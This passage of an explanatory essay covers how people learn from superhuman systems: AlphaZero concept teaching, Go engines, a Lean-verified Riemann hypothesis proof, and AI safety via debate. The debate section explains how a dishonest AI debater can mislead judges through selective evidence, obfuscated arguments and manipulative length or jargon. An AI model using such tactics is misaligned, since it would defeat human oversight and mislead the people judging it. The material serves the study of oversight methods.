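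In the researchers' experiment with networks, student networks trained on one concept's prototypes improved more, even on random positions, than those trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore taught something more general than the concept. The grandmasters may likewise have picked up some of AlphaZero's general style. Since each player studied different concepts, the researchers could have tested this by including puzzles from another player's set in the last phase. If the players had improved as much on those, the gain would not have been specific to what they studied.

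Chance is a less likely explanation, but the paper overstates the evidence against it. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With eight rises, three ties and two falls, all in whole puzzles, the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.32. At that value, chance would produce an average change this large about 2 per cent of the time, so the result is still suggestive. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

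Comparison groups are easier to arrange with ordinary players than with grandmasters. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used a chess lesson on two basic tactics, forks and pins. Some learners received recommended moves without explanations, some received a placebo explanation, and some received an explanation they could act on. A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but contains nothing useful, so comparing the groups separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of being given a reason at all.

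### What the players did not receive

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. They studied positions and good continuations, which is how chess players normally build the chunks that let them work around the limit on working memory. This also meant that nobody had to put each pattern into words, which the researchers could hardly do themselves.

Schut and colleagues tried with the concept from the bishop puzzle. Another of its prototypes begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term or defensive ends, often while improving the placement of one's own pieces. That description would fit many good chess plans, and they admit that it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept still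 improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

The test measured only how closely the players' moves matched AlphaZero's, on about four positions per concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more demanding test for superhuman chess concepts, in which the learner must predict whether a concept is present in a new position. Every puzzle in the grandmasters' final phase was an example of a concept they had studied, so they never had to recognise a position where it didn't apply. A player who had learned to provoke pawn moves in every position could have done well on the test despite playing badly in real games.

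### The concepts that never reached the players

The 13 concepts are a biased sample of what AlphaZero knows. The method could find only concepts that take the form of a single direction with few weights, and the researchers assumed that one concept explains a whole plan. They then kept only concepts that an older version of AlphaZero could learn from examples. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, but some of those were familiar or useless, so the figure doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge can't be taught, which remains unknown.

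The student also had the same architecture as the teacher and had already learned chess in the same way, so it could presumably learn some concepts that would mean nothing to a person. The players failed to improve on five of the 13 concepts that passed the filter, although with four puzzles per concept, some of those failures may be due to chance.

Some evidence suggests that the strongest parts of a chess network are the hardest to connect with human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may still contain these concepts in a form their method didn't detect. But if those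 layers use unfamiliar ideas, a course of teachable concepts will leave out much of what makes the system strong, and the pupils will have no way to notice.

### Putting a strategy into words

Chess engines can list the best moves, so several groups have tried using language models to turn those lists into advice. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, measured how well a player does after reading the advice. For 100 puzzles, they gave a language model the engine's best move in each position and the opponent's three best replies at every turn.

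Keeping only three of the opponent's replies per turn already leaves out a great deal. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a puzzle in which the opponent moves twice has about 35 × 35 = 1,225 sequences of replies, of which only nine are kept.

In the main experiments, the players were also language models. The descriptions helped them, but usually less than the raw list of moves did. Concept names alone, such as "fork" or "king safety", made little difference. Cui and colleagues conclude that putting a strategy into words is useful but loses information. They report that the descriptions helped human players too.

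They also tested the advice against replies other than the most likely one, and they use noughts and crosses to show why. Suppose the second player follows five rules in order: win if possible, block a win, take the centre, take a corner, take a side. These rules secure a draw if the first player starts in the centre. But if the first player takes a corner and then the opposite corner, the second player, following the rules, takes a third corner. The first player blocks the resulting threat by taking the last corner, which creates two threats, and wins. Someone who had only seen games that started in the centre would think the rules were safe.

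Language models also tend to explain engine moves using features that are easy to see. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested whether the ideas in eight models' explanations also separated good positions from bad ones in continuations the models had not seen. Many explanations relied on surface features that did not carry over to those continuations. Even a good score on this test would not show that the engine had used those ideas.

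### Explanations that AI judges liked and learners did not need

A larger experiment had the comparison group that the grandmaster study lacked. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach people how to find a fault with as few tests as possible. The best strategy is to choose the test that splits the remaining possibilities most evenly. If a share p of the possible faults lies on one side of the split, the test is worth

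H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four is worth 1 bit, and one that splits them one and seven is worth 0.54.

One program learned this strategy from examples of electrical circuits. Two language models translated the result into plain English, and another condensed it into an explanation. Three AI judges then scored the explanations, and the researchers checked the best-rated quarter by hand and chose one for each of three lessons. The hand check was necessary because, in one lesson, other highly rated explanations ignored how the circuit was wired.

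The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from practice problems with feedback, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 instead read short explanations by experts. All then answered 15 questions, five each about circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The groups did not differ significantly on any topic (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. On circuits, those given the experts' text scored about one standard deviation higher than those given no explanation, while the language models' text made no significant difference. Ai and colleagues think the models' text was too long and elaborate for the task. That fits what is known about working memory, but the comparison was exploratory and involved fewer than 20 people per group on average. In the planned analysis,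 the experts' text didn't help significantly either, so the experiment is weak evidence that people explain better than language models. It does show that people can learn about as much from examples with feedback as from examples with an added explanation.

The AI judges rated explanations from the language models above hand-written templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments, and they marked the templates down for lacking context and depth. A company that used such judges to improve its explanations could end up with longer ones that teach less.

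### What professionals have picked up from engines

Outside the laboratory, professional players have studied superhuman engines for years, mostly by comparing their own moves with the engine's. Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, analysed 11.6 million moves by elite chess players between 1985 and 2021. The players improved steadily, with no marked jump after neural-network engines arrived in the late 2010s. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style", though a change of style doesn't necessarily mean better moves.

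The quality of professional Go players' moves had been stable until a free neural-network engine came out in 2017. Move quality then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years, according to research that Bilalić and colleagues summarise, and young players gained most. Players in the Korean army, who had no access to such engines, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it likely that the engines caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which ideas the players learned.

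*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the highest human Go rating at no more than 3,900 Elo points and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, at 5,185. By the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) examines how many things a player has to consider together. Its measure, "tension", is high when many groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another, so that one move affects several of them. Tension in professional games was fairly stable from 1980 to 2007, began rising after 2008, and was highest in 2016–2019, just after AlphaGo beat a top professional. It has stayed above its old level since. Engines probably contributed, although the rise began well before AlphaGo. Professionals make more mistakes as unsettled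 fights accumulate, while the engines' error rates stay low. People therefore seem to have learned to enter such positions without learning to play them as well as the engines do.

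## A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis too long to read

A computer can check a mathematical proof before anyone understands it, whereas a Go player who copies an engine's move finds out only later in the game whether it helped. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and no paper explained it. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

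The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the sum defining the Riemann zeta function therefore equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, where it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part ½.

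Those points determine how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, which is 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The hypothesis guarantees that the error there is below about 550, and that it never grows much faster than the square root of the number counted up to. Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that assumed the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version, which limits the error in the same way for other sets of primes, such as those with a given last digit.

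### What Lean checked

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or earlier results by fixed rules of logic. A small program called the kernel makes the final check. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before relying on such a check. Does the Lean statement match the theorem people have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

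Computers can answer the last three, but a person has to answer the first. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and can't be proved. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a library accidentally defined ζ so that it was never zero, the Riemann hypothesis would have a one-line proof.

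Some statements are hard to check. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular groups. OpenAI released about 290 results with Lean code in October, and the code for around 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem.

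The Riemann hypothesis is an easier case because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two of the code's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. To learn what Alpöge proved, a reader needs only those two files and Mathlib's definitions. The definitions do contain an oddity, because the zeta function has no value at s = 1 but Lean requires one. Mathlib therefore assigns a value, and the statement excludes that point.

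Lean has had a kernel bug before, so people also ran the proof through checkers that other programmers wrote in other languages. Two of these checkers have a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof if ordinary set theory is sound. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend, and that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

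### What a reader no longer has to trust

With this certificate, a reader can believe the theorem without trusting anyone's summary of the proof. It doesn't matter that Anthropic gains from the publicity. Nor does it matter that Claude may have chosen among many possible proofs, because every valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes the same theorem. By contrast, an adviser can change the forecast for a fund by choosing which of nine stories to tell about it.

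A readable proof without a certificate gives less assurance that it is correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Several readers used AI models to find problems in it within about eight hours, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

But the certificate covers only the code. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written proof that came with it. Lean can establish a theorem without checking the explanation that accompanies it, and a reader who hears that a paper "is checked in Lean" may easily believe both the theorem and the explanation. Alpöge avoided this problem by releasing no written proof.

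### Reading the code

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems. It came in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, not counting comments. The table assumes a person reads one line every five seconds, which is fast for dense formulas. The last column assumes the reader combines lines into groups of four, then combines those groups in fours, and so on, much as the runner S.F. did with digits.

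| Version | Lines | Reading without a break | Eight hours a day | Levels of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 2.7 years | 8.1 years | 12 |
| Readable | 300,000 | 417 hours | 52 days | 9 |
| Compact | 76,000 | 106 hours | 13 days | 8 |

The compact edition is short enough to read, since a professional could easily spare thirteen days for such a famous theorem, but it is still far too long to hold in mind. Shortening the proof about 220-fold removes only four of the twelve levels of grouping, and the reader still has to find good groups at the other eight. Real proofs also don't divide into groups this neatly, because a line often depends on a result thousands of lines away. The edition for human readers is about four times as long as the compact one, because a person needs more structure than a computer does.

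An expert can skip some of the proof. Jay (2026) reports in a Chinese news article, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original proof. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. But the original proof had 17 million lines, so the final argument alone is more than a million lines long, and only one of the original files contained any comments.

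The original length also exaggerates the difficulty. Alpöge had said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and said most of the material was probably unnecessary. Further shortening has been harder. After more than 2,000 further changes, the readable edition was still about 480,000 lines long, including comments (Dehaye, 2026, *News from the front lines of AI disruption*).

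### Which idea was the key one

Several accounts of the proof have since appeared, and they emphasise different ideas. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a version of the hypothesis for polynomials. A polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeated roots separately. Stepanov limits the number of points of some kind by building a polynomial of degree D that has a root at each of them, repeated M times, so there can be at most D/M points. For example, if D is 1,000 and M is 50, there are at most 20.

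Mathematicians detect repeated roots by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The proof instead uses a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says earlier ideas led him and Claude to consider such chains, and credits Claude with suggesting the length. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, so for primes up to a trillion it would have about a million.

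An illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate puts an upper bound on certain weighted sums over the primes, after subtracting their expected trend. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to such a sum. If the sum runs up to y and the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows like y^β. At y = 10^40, a zero with real part 0.75 would produce a wave roughly 10^30 high (divided by a fixed number), while an upper bound of y^0.55 allows only 10^22, so no such zero can exist. An upper bound is enough, without a lower one, because each wave rises above zero as well as falling below it.

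The proof can bring the ceiling arbitrarily close to y^½, which rules out every zero with a real part above ½. The last step uses symmetry. Zeros off the line with real part ½ come in pairs, one on each side, so there are none on the left either.

Rubinstein's 265-page guide and Holtz's shorter paper, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), also focus on how the ceiling leads to the hypothesis. Rubinstein deduces the hypothesis from one inequality, a ceiling on a weighted sum over powers of primes. He then reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which the guide proves outright. Holtz needs a ceiling only on an average of such a sum, taken at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). Her sum uses only inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. For instance, 3 stays prime among numbers of the form a + bi, but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). She says the paper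 doesn't derive the remaining arithmetic bound.

These accounts are compatible with Alpöge's, because the theta lifts help to prove the ceiling and the waves show why the ceiling matters. But the steps the accounts explain most fully are ones number theorists already knew how to make. A reader who took Holtz's short derivation for the whole proof would miss the new part, though a careful reader won't make that mistake, because Holtz and Rubinstein both say what is missing.

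The Lean code also helps keep such accounts accurate. Two kernels have separately checked that the ceiling implies the hypothesis. A summary of a proof can therefore have its own certificate for the steps it includes, although no certificate can show that those steps are the ones most worth knowing.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador, who says he isn't a mathematician, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching deeper than any person could. On this view, the proof combined existing fields and needed no new kind of mathematics. That may be right about the mathematics, but the comparison with brute force is weak because an expert guided Claude for months. The comparison also concerns how Claude found the proof, which wouldn't tell a reader why the hypothesis is true.

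### What number theorists say they understand

Mathematicians say they understand rather little of the proof so far. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Filippo Nuccio, another number theorist, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three results from the same day by how well people had digested them and put this one last. He expected mathematicians to need some time to digest it, but noted that they could at least ask a human author for help.

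That author, Alpöge, says he has little mastery of the symmetric functions on larger groups that the proof uses, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Dehaye, who once worked on the zeta function, thinks even the shorter proof is inelegant. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. All these reports date from the first two weeks, and experts may understand much more within a year.

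Tao had argued in the summer that mathematicians should give more credit for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof". Sanderson (2026) makes a similar proposal in *If math is more than proof*. Mathematicians used to reward proofs partly because someone who could prove a theorem nearly always understood it. Now that a machine can supply the proof, he would give academic credit for "motivated explanations", which he thinks can deserve as much recognition as solving an open problem once did.

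### The four-colour theorem

Philosophers had a similar argument about a much older computer proof. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match (the four-colour theorem). They showed that any map needing a fifth colour must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer then checked that none of them could occur in the smallest such map. The computer's part was too long to check by hand.

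In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that a proof in the traditional sense must be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. He said that accepting the four-colour theorem meant relying on a kind of computer experiment, and so changing what "proof" means. He imagined Martian mathematicians who learn to trust a genius called Simon. After a while, Simon stops giving proofs and only assures them that he has checked the result, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted form of argument.

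Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to verify it, but that an argument nobody can survey may still be a proof. On this view, computers only extend what people can verify. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied the same year that ordinary proofs also contain long calculations, and that mathematicians have always relied on whoever carried them out.

Later work weakened the part of Tymoczko's objection that concerns truth. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) includes it among examples of proofs that computers have checked down to the rules of logic. Simon asks the Martians to take his word, whereas Alpöge released every step, and sceptics checked the steps with programs that neither he nor Claude had written.

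Tymoczko's objection is stronger when it concerns understanding. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. They value proofs because anyone can in principle check one without taking another person's word. "Empty" is too strong for a result that settles hundreds of conditional theorems, but De Toffoli and Duede are right that someone can know the theorem is true without learning any of the ideas behind it.

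Few people can follow the main new idea in the Riemann proof. In that respect, it is harder to understand than the four-colour proof, where mathematicians understood Appel and Haken's strategy and left only a long list of similar cases to the computer.

### Claims with no formal statement

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusually good case for certificates. Its statement is short and exact, was agreed on long before anyone had a proof, and depends on no facts about the world. Chess has equally exact claims, but a certificate for one can be far too large. A proof that White wins from a given position must include an answer to every reply by Black. With about 35 replies per turn, twenty turns could require around 10^31 lines of play.

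Claims in medicine and policy usually can't be stated as exactly as the Riemann hypothesis. Whether a patient should have an operation depends on how her body will respond and how she weighs a longer life against months of pain. An AI could prove that surgery gives higher expected survival under a stated model, but the proof would not show that the model is right. In the epidemic example, Lean could certify both forecasts of the peak (15 per cent infected and 1.5 per cent) because each follows from its own model, so a minister would still not know how many beds to prepare.

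Certificates can settle some questions about AI systems themselves. For a small enough model, a computer may be able to prove that changing an applicant's recorded race never changes the decision, which would answer a question that the summaries of the bail classifier left open. But someone still has to choose the statement to prove. The bank that refuses everyone from one housing estate could obtain this certificate even if most people on the estate were Black and most other applicants were white. The theorem would be true, but an applicant might wrongly conclude from it that the model treats both groups alike.

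A strategic plan is even harder to check. A program may be able to verify a few calculations in it, but most of its steps are judgements about how other people will react. A reader has to examine those steps directly or rely on someone motivated to find the weakest one.

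## Debate, in which an opponent chooses what the judge examines

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to find that weakest step. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie.

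In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. The first system answers Alaska and the second answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because neither side needs those points to win.

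### One path through a million end points

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting primes. Suppose the first system, the proposer, claims that 82,026 of the whole numbers from 0 to 1,048,575 are prime. The true figure is 82,025. The judge has time to test one number, but not a million.

The proposer has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong. Suppose it gives 43,390 for the lower half, which is correct, and 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. The opponent picks the upper half, and the proposer has to split that half the same way.

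| Splits so far | Numbers left | Primes claimed | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,576 | 82,026 | 82,025 |
| 1 | 524,288 | 38,636 | 38,635 |
| 17 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After 20 splits, the proposer has to maintain that 1,048,575 is prime, and the judge can see that it ends in 5.

The whole argument is a tree with 20 levels and 1,048,576 end points, one for each number. The judge followed a single path of 20 steps, with one addition at each step and one test at the end. Testing 20 numbers at random would have found the false one about once in 52,000 attempts. The path led to the error because the opponent picked the weaker branch every time. Doubling the length of the argument would add only one step to the judge's path.

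### What an opponent does to a selective summary

An explainer who works alone decides what the reader sees. In a debate, the proposer chooses the summary, but the opponent chooses which part of it the judge examines. Suppose the proposer defends the bail classifier with the summary that persuaded law students because it left out race. The opponent can name a defendant whose prediction changes when the recorded race changes. The judge can check this by running the classifier on that one case, and the proposer would lose the debate.

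When rival human advisers only reinterpret the same record, their advice can cancel out. Debate avoids this if it ends at something whose meaning everyone agrees on, such as the classifier's output.

The 2018 paper includes a small experiment in which two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit that the judge, a third program, could not see. One argued for the true digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing bright pixels, six in total. Neither could fake a pixel, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to reveal. When the six pixels were chosen at random, the judge recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When both programs had to name their digit in advance, the honest one won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures, even though it had to beat every possible lie. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to commit to a digit.

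The most successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest program could have disproved the claim that a digit was an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a line, but the rules let it show only bright pixels. So a debate can expose an omission only if its rules let the opponent show what is missing.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human judges and debaters and found that people could mislead with claims that were all true, which left the opponent no false claim to pick. They added a question to each round about which answer the claims so far support, and the opponent can contest that instead. To deal with debaters who changed the meaning of an earlier statement, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that made it. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute.

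Debate can expose a flaw only if the opponent knows about it. In the example with primes, the opponent has to know the true count for each half. If the debaters are two copies of one AI model, both may miss the same flaw, and then neither will raise it.

The judge must be able to assess the final step but may not need to understand the subject. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long in a field the judge has never studied. One side says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to a single inference. If both sides agree that a certain construction is always unique and that a given object is an example of it, the judge can conclude that the object is unique without knowing what either term means. Irving and colleagues expect readers to find this example uncomfortable, and they leave open whether people can judge such steps reliably.

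### The theory and its assumptions

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a judge can solve alone form the class P. If an AI supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, they can handle the class NP, which includes many puzzles with solutions that seem hard to find but are easy to check. With an opponent, the judge can settle statements of the form

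there is a claim x such that, for every reply y, the judge accepts x

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate can solve every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A novice who can't evaluate a master's moves can still count the score when two masters have finished playing.

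The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge needs to inspect at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate about anything a circuit of s logic gates can compute. For a circuit of a billion gates, that is 33 bits.

These results assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. In a debate about the number of primes below 2^1000, the judge would do about 1,000 additions and one test. But the debaters would have to know the counts, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes around 2^500 steps. They say they don't expect practical AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

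### Errors that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can exploit this by making an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the error. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example is whether RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits, has any prime factors other than itself. A quick test shows that it does, but finding them is far harder. A dishonest debater claims there are no such factors below some number X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which, so it has to guess. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range in the same way, and the opponent guesses again. If only one of the possible claims after 20 splits is false, an opponent who guesses every time reaches it in one of 1,048,576 debates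 on average. In the rest, the judge sees a correct final step.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to work, because the opponent could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. But they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying. In these, the debater relies on a claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a wrong answer easy to defend.

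The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be just as long. If an argument has 1,000 essential steps and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 37 per cent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough to search at random, or that stay correct unless they contain many errors.

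Their explanation of why honest arguments get so long matters for faithfulness too. An expert can be justifiably 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check, because the expert relies on concepts and instincts from experience. To convince the layperson, the expert may need a different and much longer argument. Such an argument can be honest without being faithful, since it isn't how the expert reached the answer. The expert's instincts may also not help find a mistake in it. Likewise, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version of an AI's argument that a person could judge can be too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short.

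### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the opponent's need to find the error. A prover splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last one. The prover's reward is larger the further off the estimator was, but only if the prover named the right direction.

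Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, nine of them true, and neither side can tell which one is false. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. This answer rejects the original claim, and the prover gains much only if it can point to a subclaim for which 10 per cent is badly wrong. If it picks one at random, it will probably pick a true one, where the estimator was off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator's error shrinks to about 1 point.

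Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if it can answer every subclaim itself and its argument is *stable*. They also prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power wins on average. This result does not require stability.

An argument is stable with constant ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find it works, and the prover claims that most studies do. Reversing the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 per cent chance of being wrong.

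Arguments in which every step has to hold are less stable. A prover whose only argument for a true claim is too unstable will lose, because the method can't tell that argument from an obfuscated one. The proof also lets the estimator do an enormous amount of work. The work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, and for a useful guarantee it also grows with ρ^(2d+2), where d is the number of levels. In the prime example both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2, and 20 levels give a factor of 2^42, over 4 trillion. Checking all million end points would take less computing. A practical estimator might need much less than the proof allows, but the guarantee saves work only when an argument rests on many pieces of evidence and can survive the loss of some. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors found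 and fixed the error.)

### People and weaker models as judges

Many early experiments used reading-comprehension questions and let only the debaters see the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. According to the summary of work up to 2024 in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), debate helped when it revealed text hidden from the judge, and had weak or no effects when the judge could see everything.

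Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the two statements, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

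Going by the percentages, 53 of 92 people were right after the debate. If all 92 had guessed, at least 53 would have been right about 9 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate moved people towards the truth than that it made them reliable. Combining the votes of several people who had read the same debate helped somewhat, with group accuracy rising from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent. Discussing the debate with other people made almost no difference.

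Persuasive style can also affect the verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as extra length or unnecessary jargon. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt might have a smaller effect.

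People were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain some of this gap.

In both experiments, the debate ended after a fixed number of turns rather than at a step the judge could check, so the participants had to decide whose account was more believable. That is much harder than seeing that a number ends in 5.

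Experiments with AI judges come closer to the original proposal because their questions have answers that a computer can verify. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a weaker judge and a stronger debater, on programming and logic problems. A critic read a proposed answer and said whether it agreed. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising right answers, and the judge tended to summarise its objections rather than check them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these failures are consistent with the two conditions for debate, that the opponent knows of the flaw and that the judge can assess the final step.

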